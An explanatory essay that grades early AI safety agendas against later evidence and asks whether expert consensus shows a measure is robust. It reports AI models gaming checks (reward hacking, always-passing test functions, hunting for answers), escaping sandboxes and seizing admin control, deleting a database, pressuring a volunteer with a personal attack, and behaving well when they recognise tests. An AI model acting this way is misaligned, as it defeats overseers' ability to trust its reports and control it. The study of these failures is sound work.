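"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) called for research on economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, including which jobs AI would automate first and who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. For each area of computer science, it also described longer-term research on much more capable AI. Topics included systems that manipulate their own reward signals, "containers" for AI that might misbehave, and corrigible systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown. The authors thought a modest investment made sense even if such AI was unlikely, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

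Elon Musk signed the letter and gave $10 million for research. Kumar (2015) writes in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the letter's evidence of agreement among leading researchers moved Musk to fund the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,186,000. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015).

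The projects' topics ranged from the economic effects of AI to human control of weapons. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), Katja Grace reported that a small award of $49,310 would support her project for another year. She later led the large survey in which AI researchers estimated the risk of extinction.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a narrower list of five problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) dealt only with accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed AI. The researchers thought that discussing superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, and they wanted problems that people could start experimenting on at once. They illustrated all five with an imaginary office cleaning robot.

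"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) groups five problems by what goes wrong in the design. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the system may do harm while learning (safe exploration) or meet conditions it never trained for (distributional shift).

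### MIRI's different starting point

MIRI started from a superintelligent system and asked what theory people would need before trusting it. In its 2014 agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called for better foundations for reasoning and decision-making. One of MIRI's research problems concerned an AI system that designs its successor. The system would need to confirm that the successor reasons correctly, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from proving in the obvious way that an equally powerful one is sound.

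Amodei and colleagues called MIRI's work more philosophical than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. MIRI moved somewhat closer to their approach in 2016 with a second agenda, on machine learning, which included limiting side effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of simple test environments, cited both MIRI agendas alongside the 2015 and 2016 papers as attempts to turn safety concerns into technical problems.

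MIRI had some part in the consensus. Two of its leading figures signed the 2015 letter, Fallenstein won one of the grants, and Russell and colleagues included several of its topics among their long-term priorities. But its theory has had little visible effect on how companies build AI, and its own recent work looks different from that theory. Rogero's (2026) survey for the institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, covers tests of commercial models, which is much closer to what Amodei and colleagues had in mind.

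### A scorecard

For each priority, the table gives a rough judgment of whether the problem appeared in real systems, whether research followed, and whether the methods proposed at the time worked.

| Priority | Did the problem appear? | Did research follow? | Did the proposed methods work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (2015) | Yes, developers cannot prove how leading models will behave | Yes | Not for the most advanced models |
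| Validity (2015) | Yes, mainly as reward hacking | Yes | Partly |
| Security (2015) | Yes, including attacks by AI agents | Yes | Partly, but containers have failed |
| Control (2015) | Mostly in laboratory tests | Yes | The theory has not produced a reliably corrigible system |
| Economics, law and ethics (2015) | Yes | Yes | The authors mostly posed questions |
| Side effects (2016) | Yes, once agents could act on real systems | Yes, often in toy environments | Little sign of it outside them |
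| Reward hacking (2016) | Yes, very widely | Yes | Partly |
| Scalable oversight (2016) | Yes | Yes | Partly, with one great commercial success |
| Safe exploration (2016) | In a few cases | Yes, and much came before | Usually, until the containment fails |
| Distributional shift (2016) | Yes | Yes | Broad training probably helped most |

How to verify AI systems was a good question, and it remains unanswered after ten years. Russell and colleagues pointed to seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a specification. They wrote that a proof about an AI agent has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". Even with a flawless proof, the system can be harmful if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. The obstacle is that nobody knows how to write down either the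 assumptions or the requirements in full for a model that talks to millions of people.

### Reward hacking

A cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for how much bleach it uses can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to become more common as AI systems and their environments became more complex.

They were right that the problem would spread. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested on hacking tasks with fixed rules tried to cheat some of the time. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, first in the project's history and then in more obscure places.

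Asking models not to cheat does not help much. In 2025, the evaluator METR found a model reward hacking in 80% of attempts at one task. The rate was 70% when METR told the model not to reward hack and 95% when METR told it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, though differences this small may be chance.

It is less clear that more capable models cheat more often. AISI found no such trend, and Rogero reports mixed results from other studies. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That suggests training can reduce the problem considerably, but a model that rarely cheats can still do a lot of damage if it has become better at cheating.

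Much research followed, including *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which describes an adaptation of the 2017 gridworlds for language models. Without any training on the task, leading models scored well on the visible reward but poorly on a hidden safety objective. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not correct this.

The 2016 remedies have a mixed record:

- Careful engineering, such as closing off ways to cheat, does reduce cheating, but models blocked from one shortcut often look for another.
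- A cap on rewards was never going to stop the robot from closing its eyes, as the authors admitted. Software tests that a model simply passes or fails already have a cap, and models cheat on them anyway.
- Reward pretraining means fixing the reward function before the agent starts work, so that the agent cannot influence it. But the agent can still exploit its flaws. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins. Models learned to mention them, and their answers went into training later models, which became fixated on goblins too.
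- Trip wires are deliberate weaknesses that reveal a cheat. AISI ran an accidental version when it misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

Some of the more promising methods are newer. In "inoculation prompting", developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that it does not learn to disobey instructions when it cheats. This makes reward hacking less likely to spread to other bad behaviour, though researchers do not fully understand why, and the method has gaps. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to write its own test function, which always reported success. Under one prompt, 49.8% of its answers included both such a function and a wrong solution. A new training method effectively suppressed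 the habit.

### Scalable oversight

A user who spent hours inspecting the office could tell whether the robot had done a good job, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The robot has to learn from signals that take less time to check, such as whether the user looks happy.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe one of the first real-world cases, a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson system. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to use, and the project closed without winning doctors' confidence.

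The problem is now routine for AI agents, whose work can take more time to check than people have. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how the evaluators counted its cheating, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Asking models about their own work is not a reliable substitute for checking it, since in AISI's experiments they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

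This problem also produced the greatest success of the 2016 list. Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward from a small number of human judgments, an idea that others had already tried. Amodei and his coauthor Paul Christiano then helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became a standard way to train chatbots. Its limits are the ones that Amodei and colleagues worried about. Rogero describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat also became deceptive. Human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, which are harder for people to judge.

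### Side effects

A robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its designer could penalise breaking vases, but there are too many things in an office to list.

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any change from a room's starting state. Such a robot would also try to undo changes made by people, such as moving a chair. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still can be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising an agent's influence, measured in bits of information. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not.

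Researchers worked on these ideas for years. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites several impact penalties and test environments, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports some progress from treating the stated reward as incomplete. But none of the ten principles for AI agents in the 2026 Singapore companion report is an impact penalty. Least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, is closer to another 2016 suggestion, which was to keep a robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. People now set that limit themselves instead of training the agent to prefer it.

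Real cases of side effects appeared once agents had access to important systems, such as the company database that one agent deleted in 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack was part of the agent's plan, so it was not a side effect in the 2016 sense.

### Safe exploration

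"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrates the problem of safe exploration with a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Of the paper's five problems, this one has held up least well, partly because language models learn a great deal from existing text, without taking actions that could cause damage.

Raji and Dobbe give the example of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and its human operator was looking at a phone. Uber was exposing the public to the risk of its learning by gathering data for its software on public roads, but the car was not trying out an unfamiliar action. Investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", because managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe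 conclude that lists of technical problems miss failures like this, where people do not use an existing safeguard.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is a much better example. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal system during training, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate and then broke out onto the internet.

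Amodei and colleagues proposed letting an agent explore freely where it could do no lasting harm, as a drone can when flying high above the ground. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, applies the same idea to AI agents. It works only if the agent cannot get out, and an AI agent, unlike the drone, might look for a way out.

### Distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use chemicals too harsh for an office, or wash the office dog with soap. The main danger is that it does not detect when its training no longer applies.

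Rogero cites models trained to spot pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. These models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

One statistical remedy was to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. If *p*₀(*x*) is how common an example is in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how common it is in use, each example gets a weight of *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). If 10% of a speech system's training clips are noisy but half the clips it processes in use are, each noisy training clip gets a weight of 5. If only one training clip in a thousand is noisy, that weight rises to 500, so a few odd recordings can dominate the result. The method fails if the training set has no noisy clips, because there is nothing to reweight.

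Another suggestion was to train on many kinds of data. Language models are now trained on far more varied data than anyone used in 2016. This probably explains why they can handle so many unfamiliar requests, though they still do not reliably detect their own errors.

### What the early authors missed

Amodei and colleagues mentioned language models in passing, as systems that might confidently produce offensive text. They concentrated on agents that learn from rewards and on classifiers, but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI.

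The 2015 and 2016 papers both touched on misuse. Russell and colleagues thought people would probably use AI in cyberattacks, and Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a criminal training a "smart hacker" system. But the 2016 paper set misuse aside as a related problem, and neither group discussed what happens when a developer releases a model's weights and can no longer withdraw it.

Both papers describe **evaluation** as work for researchers, not for permanent outside organisations. The 2015 paper came closest to suggesting such an organisation when it mentioned a proposal for a US robotics commission. By contrast, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release test of a model and reviews of companies' risk assessments.

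**Models that recognise tests** are a partial exception. Amodei and colleagues warned, in a single sentence, that a capable agent might "see through" a trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. Models' ability to recognise tests is now one of the main obstacles to testing AI.

### Did the agendas predict the field or shape it?

The priorities of 2015 and 2016 probably both predicted problems and shaped the research. The spread of reward hacking counts as a successful prediction, because a list of priorities does not make commercial models cheat and developers have good reasons not to want models that do. The prediction had a precedent, since Amodei and colleagues already knew of a circuit that was supposed to evolve into a timekeeper but instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

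The influence on research is clearest in the funding and the people. The 2015 letter led to Musk's grants, and one of those grants supported Christiano while he worked on the 2016 paper. Researchers still cite that paper when they define reward hacking.

The 2025 Singapore agenda keeps verification and control and includes the same question about building the right system. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped plan it, and its contributors include Richard Mallah, who helped draft the 2015 paper, and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 one. Tegmark and colleagues may have kept the framework because it was their own rather than because it was right, so the agenda is weaker confirmation of the earlier priorities than an independent one would be.

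Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that the number per year had risen since 2016. They assume that the spread of deep learning explains part of this, so the growth alone does not show that the agendas shaped the field. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, an old concern in machine learning, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including corrigibility. The smallest group would probably be larger if the agendas had been steering most peer-reviewed research.

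The institute's files may contain better evidence. It turned down roughly 260 applicants in 2015, and some of them must have come close to winning. The grants changed little if those applicants went on to do much the same research as the winners, but they mattered if most of those applicants left the subject. Someone could also check whether the number of papers on side effects, a neglected topic in 2016, grew faster after the list came out than the number on safe exploration, which already had a large literature.

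## Does wide agreement show that a measure is robust?

Wide agreement shows that a measure is acceptable, in that no group vetoes it, but the measure may still not be robust. A robust measure works tolerably well under every threat model that people take seriously. Agreement would show robustness if every threat model were represented by a group that vetoed any measure that did badly under it. In practice, groups often accept anything they think is better than nothing, and some threat models have no group representing them.

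### Four measures under three threat models

The table uses invented scores, from 0 for a disaster to 100 for a very good outcome. Regret is how far a measure's score falls below the best score under the same threat model. For example, if misalignment is the main danger, a halt scores highest at 70 and voluntary tests score 10, so their regret is 60.

| Measure | Misuse is the main danger | Misalignment is the main danger | AI causes only ordinary harms | Worst score | Largest regret |
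|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests before release | 40 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Mandatory tests and stronger public defences | 80 | 30 | 65 | 30 | 40 |
| Licences for a few developers | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Global halt | 60 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Nothing new, for comparison | 35 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 65 |

Suppose three groups each believe a different threat model, and each vetoes any measure that would do worse than doing nothing if its model is right. Only voluntary tests would pass, because the group that expects ordinary harms vetoes everything else. A cautious official who doesn't know which group is right might choose licences, because their worst score is the highest. Another might minimize the largest regret and choose mandatory tests. Neither would choose voluntary tests, which have the lowest worst score of the four measures.

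The least worried group has the most influence in this example, because strict measures seem most burdensome to people who expect little danger. This may partly explain why, as Maria Ressa said of the UN Panel, agreement among 40 scientists gives governments the minimum level of the scientists' concern.

There may also be no robust measure. If a tolerable result means a score of at least 30, licences and mandatory tests both qualify. If it means at least 50, none of the four measures qualifies, even if experts widely agree on one.

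Someone can still reasonably prefer voluntary tests, because comparing worst scores or regrets ignores how likely each threat model is. If misuse and misalignment are equally likely to be the main danger, mandatory tests have the better average score only when each has more than about a 23% chance. A skeptic who thinks both are unlikely is therefore consistent in rejecting mandatory tests.

### When is agreement evidence?

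Agreement can be evidence that a measure works. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a group's majority is more likely to be right than a single member if each member is right more than half the time and their judgments are independent. If each expert has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of 11 experts has about a 75% chance of being right, and the majority of 101 has about a 98% chance. But if each expert has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 has about a 2% chance.

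Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* stresses. It could apply to a vote on whether DNA suppliers would spot an order for a known pathogen, but whether screening is worth the burden on honest laboratories depends partly on values, so a vote on that question reflects preferences as well as knowledge. The theorem therefore gives more reason to trust agreement on findings than agreement on recommendations.

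Independence is the harder condition to meet. People who have never spoken to each other can make the same mistake because they read the same studies or learned the same methods, and a secret ballot does not prevent this. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position. Adding members helps such a panel interpret its evidence correctly, but does not help when the evidence is misleading. If the evidence is misleading on one question in ten, a panel that follows it will be wrong on that question however many members it has.

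### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

A hundred experts can give about as much information as three independent experts if their errors are moderately correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

In the simplest case, *n* experts estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *k* independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

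*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent experts. Ten experts are equivalent to 2.7, so the other 90 add little more than half an independent expert. Adding more experts cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for the AI panels, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. With a correlation of 0.05, the same 100 people would count as about 17 independent people. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that the level of agreement between judges varies a good deal between fields. The AI documents overlap in membership, which is a reason to expect a fairly high ρ.

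The formula also shows why agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from opponents than from people who think alike. If two experts tend to err in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5, they count as much as four independent experts. The article that Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with three people who co-wrote "AI 2027" may therefore be better evidence for the points both sides agree on than another hundred signatures from people who think alike.

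When advisers' judgments are correlated, they agree unanimously more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. At a correlation of 0.2 this happened on about one in 2,000, and at 0.5 on about one in 67. At least two advisers took each side on about 95% of questions when they were independent, but on only 63% at a correlation of 0.5. Someone who saw only the votes might mistake the greater agreement for greater accuracy, although each adviser was still right 70% of the time.

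One remedy is to give more weight to people with better judgment. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that Condorcet's result is unlikely to hold for a large group of voters whose competence is unknown, but almost certain to hold if more rational voters get suitable extra weight. This remedy is hard to apply to AI risk because people disagree about whose judgment is better. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, the worried group were specialists in the subject, while most of the skeptics had an excellent record of predicting other things.

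### Miller's three conditions

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that people who cannot check a claim themselves may trust expert agreement on it when knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. They therefore have to rule out other explanations, such as luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front.

Experts can present a united front even when they disagree. In 1956, leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would claim the subject for themselves if geneticists seemed divided, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

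Miller uses the history of stomach ulcers to argue that a large and varied group can agree and still be wrong, because its members' biases don't always cancel out. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, but the usual cause was a bacterium. Several separate influences supported the mistake. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, bacteria could not survive in the stomach according to accepted physiology, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to challenge the consensus. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

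Miller thinks knowledge is probably the best explanation for a consensus when the experts share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. These conditions can be met to different degrees, and the AI documents meet them better for some findings than for the measures they discuss.

**Shared standards** include agreement on what the key terms mean. Miller cites the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, whose consensus document used phrases such as "women's empowerment" that each side could interpret in its own way. "Risk thresholds" is similarly open to interpretation in the AI documents, since none of them gives a number.

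AI experts also lack a common method of estimating risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that there is no consensus on best practice. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor's parts might fail and combine the probabilities, but this is much harder for an AI system that people can use for almost anything. Most research on catastrophic AI risk still describes scenarios without a systematic way to compare how likely they are. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may have reached that judgment by incompatible methods.

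**Different kinds of evidence** agree most strongly on the risk of cyberattacks. Tests show that models are skilled at finding software flaws, attackers have used models in real operations, and the number of flaws people find has risen sharply. Evidence for the risk of AI-enabled biological attacks comes mainly from tests and expert judgment. The evidence that the recommended measures work is weaker still, as the UN Panel found when it looked at governance instruments.

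**Social diversity** matters even when the evidence looks strong. Miller imagines that studies of several kinds all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies funded every one. The funding would then explain their agreement better than the truth of the finding would. AI companies raise a similar concern because outsiders depend on them for access to models and for much of the data. Having members of varied nationalities, as the UN Panel does, doesn't solve this if they rely on the same companies' reports.

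According to Miller, members of a group reach a consensus when they agree to let a claim stand as the group's position, even if some of them do not believe it. It is therefore normal for a panel member to sign a report without accepting every sentence, so the number of signatures overstates how many people hold each view.

### Did climate scientists play down the danger?

Climate science has a much longer record of consensus than AI, and people can compare its predictions with what happened. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists' assessments had erred "on the side of least drama", meaning they were more likely to understate change than exaggerate it.

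The clearest example was sea level. In 2001, the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rise averaged 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than any model in the IPCC's 2007 report had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release. Temperature predictions were more accurate, and the IPCC's view of hurricanes was close to that of a later expert review.

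Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists fear raising a false alarm more than understating a threat. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

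The need to agree can have the same effect. When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, new observations had shown that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than the models predicted. The IPCC had no reliable way to forecast future changes in the flow of ice, so it left most of that contribution out of its headline range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, and warned of the omission. This contribution was the least certain part of the problem and the part that could do the most damage. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

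*Science is the Shortcut* (2013), a critique by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., disputes the pattern. He counted 11 predictions in the paper, of which five were accurate, five too low and one too high. The IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, so a different selection could give a different result. He also quotes a former IPCC chair who said the mistakes found in that report all seemed to overstate the effects of climate change.

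His count makes the evidence look weak. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least five of six predictions would be too low about 11% of the time. Several of the predictions also concern sea level, so they are not independent. But Brysse and colleagues do not rely only on the count, because their interviews and the Antarctic case show how caution could enter an assessment. One ozone scientist told them that researchers' best guesses for some climate scenarios had been worse than the published ones.

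Later checks of the IPCC's sea-level projections have been more favourable. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC's 1996 report projected almost 8 centimetres of rise over 30 years, and the actual rise was 9. But it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly offset this one. Slangen et al. (2022) found that projections from the IPCC's fifth assessment were also highly consistent with observations. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) reports that models still leave out some ice processes and may underestimate sea-level rise.

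The IPCC's consensus has therefore been a fairly good guide to the most likely outcome and a weaker one to extremes that depend on poorly understood processes. Loss of control of AI is one such extreme. But the climate record does not show whether the AI documents understate or overstate the risk. A pessimist can argue that AI panels face the same pressure to sound moderate, while a skeptic can reply that they contain an unusual number of people who chose the field because they were worried.

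### Medical consensus conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a programme of consensus conferences in 1977 and has since closed it. According to *About the Consensus Development Program*, NIH held a conference when there was strong evidence on a medical topic but most doctors had not yet changed their practice, so the panels were meant to spread knowledge more than to create it. AI experts often write their statements earlier, when the evidence is still weak, so a successful medical conference would be only a limited precedent for them.

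Even so, the National Academies' *Consensus Development at the NIH* lists critics' complaints that some of the programme's panels had received incomplete or misrepresented data, that some recommendations had no supporting evidence, and that the choice of panellists and speakers was biased. These complaints concern particular conferences and do not show how often the panels' conclusions were wrong.

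The National Academies also noted that some treatments had spread widely without reliable information about their benefits and risks. A treatment's popularity among doctors was therefore poor evidence that it worked, and the popularity of an AI safety measure is poor evidence for the same reason.

Philosophers still disagree about what the conferences achieved. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* describes a dispute between Miriam Solomon, a critic of the programme, and Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel, who answered her. It takes a middle position and proposes re-examining past conferences to see whether opening them to the public changed the recommendations. Nobody could examine most AI statements this way, because their organisers have not published enough about how the drafts changed.

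A review of Solomon's *Making Medical Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how the book follows medicine from consensus panels to evidence-based medicine, which ranks studies by their design and usually puts randomised trials near the top. AI safety has no comparable ranking, and for some questions one is hardly possible. Researchers can run a trial to test whether a chatbot helps novices with a laboratory task, but not to test whether a treaty prevents loss of control.

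### What if the model recognises the test?

Few AI safety measures are as widely accepted as testing models before release. All four main sets of documents include it, and nearly all the experts in Schuett's 2023 survey supported it. Testing also has advantages for its supporters that don't depend on how well it works. Companies can keep releasing models that pass, governments can act without banning anything, and researchers get funding to design the tests. This resembles the ulcer case, in which separate interests all favoured the same conclusion.

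These supporters all assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use. That became harder to believe in 2026, because models such as Claude 4.6 often said they suspected they were being tested. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, but its testers can no longer assume that it is behaving as usual.

An example with invented figures shows why more testers may not help. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a laboratory's tests catch nine in ten of the dangerous ones and never fail a safe one. A model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, and if it passes at ten laboratories whose errors are independent, the chance is negligible. Now suppose that eight in ten dangerous models recognise tests and behave well throughout, while the tests still catch nine in ten of the rest. A model that passes one laboratory's tests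 then has an 8.4% chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes at all ten still has an 8.2% chance.

This weakness matters more under some threat models than others. A model that translates badly into Tigrinya will probably do so whether or not it recognises the test. Tests for misuse are less reliable, because a model might hide a dangerous skill. Tests for misalignment are the least reliable, because a system with aims its developers would reject has the most reason to behave well while they are watching. Pre-release testing is therefore less robust than its wide support suggests, especially for people whose main concern is misalignment.

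The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which happened during training and testing, undermined another shared assumption, that testing a model is itself safe.

Testing is still useful. In the example, a failed test proves that a model is dangerous, though a pass is only weak evidence that it is safe. Researchers can also remove clues that a model is being tested and look for signs that such clues change its behaviour. But a government that wants protection from a common failure also needs some measures that do not rely on the model's good behaviour in tests, such as limiting what an agent can access and repairing the software it might attack.

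The experts knew about the problem but continued to support testing because they had no better replacement. Their choice was reasonable, but it is not evidence that the tests work.

### Why acceptance can be part of what works

The best argument for consensus is that a measure protects people only if it is adopted and stays in force after the next election, and wide agreement makes both more likely. Judging a measure only by how well it would work if everyone obeyed it ignores much of what determines its effect.

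In the earlier table, suppose that misalignment is the main danger and that voluntary tests have a 90% chance of adoption. Voluntary tests score 10 if governments and companies adopt them and 5 if not, so their average is 9.5. Mandatory tests with stronger defences score 30 if adopted and 5 if not, so they have the higher average only if their chance of adoption is above 18%. An official who puts that chance at 10% and can campaign for only one of the two should choose voluntary tests, even if sure that misalignment is the main danger.

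Wide acceptance of a measure matters most when one refusal can defeat it. If nine of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, someone who wants a pathogen can go to the tenth. A mild screening rule that all ten follow may prevent more attacks than a strict one that nine follow. Air filters and software repairs, however, help the hospital that installs them whatever other hospitals do.

Support from several parties and countries also makes a rule harder to reverse, though that support takes longer to gather. The Biden administration's order that made developers report safety tests lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. Companies are unlikely to build expensive procedures around a rule they expect to disappear.

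Experts can add legitimacy. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if it draws on real expertise and is open to the scientists concerned. He also wants the result to be credible, meaning that it comes from such a process, rests on evidence and is free of outside coercion. He links the IPCC's reports to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission targets for rich countries, and to the Paris Agreement of 2015. But scientific agreement did not make either treaty secure. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and has twice decided to leave the Paris Agreement.

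These arguments justify giving acceptance some weight, but a popular measure can still be ineffective. In the table, voluntary tests would score only 10 if misalignment were the main danger, even with a 100% chance of adoption.

Experts can also change a measure's chance of adoption. Asking only for what every group already accepts may keep stricter measures unpopular, while explaining why a stricter one is needed may make it easier to pass. A mild measure can affect later policy too. Voluntary tests might give regulators the staff and experience to run mandatory ones, or let a government claim that it has already dealt with the problem. People who disagree about which is more likely can reasonably disagree about whether to sign.
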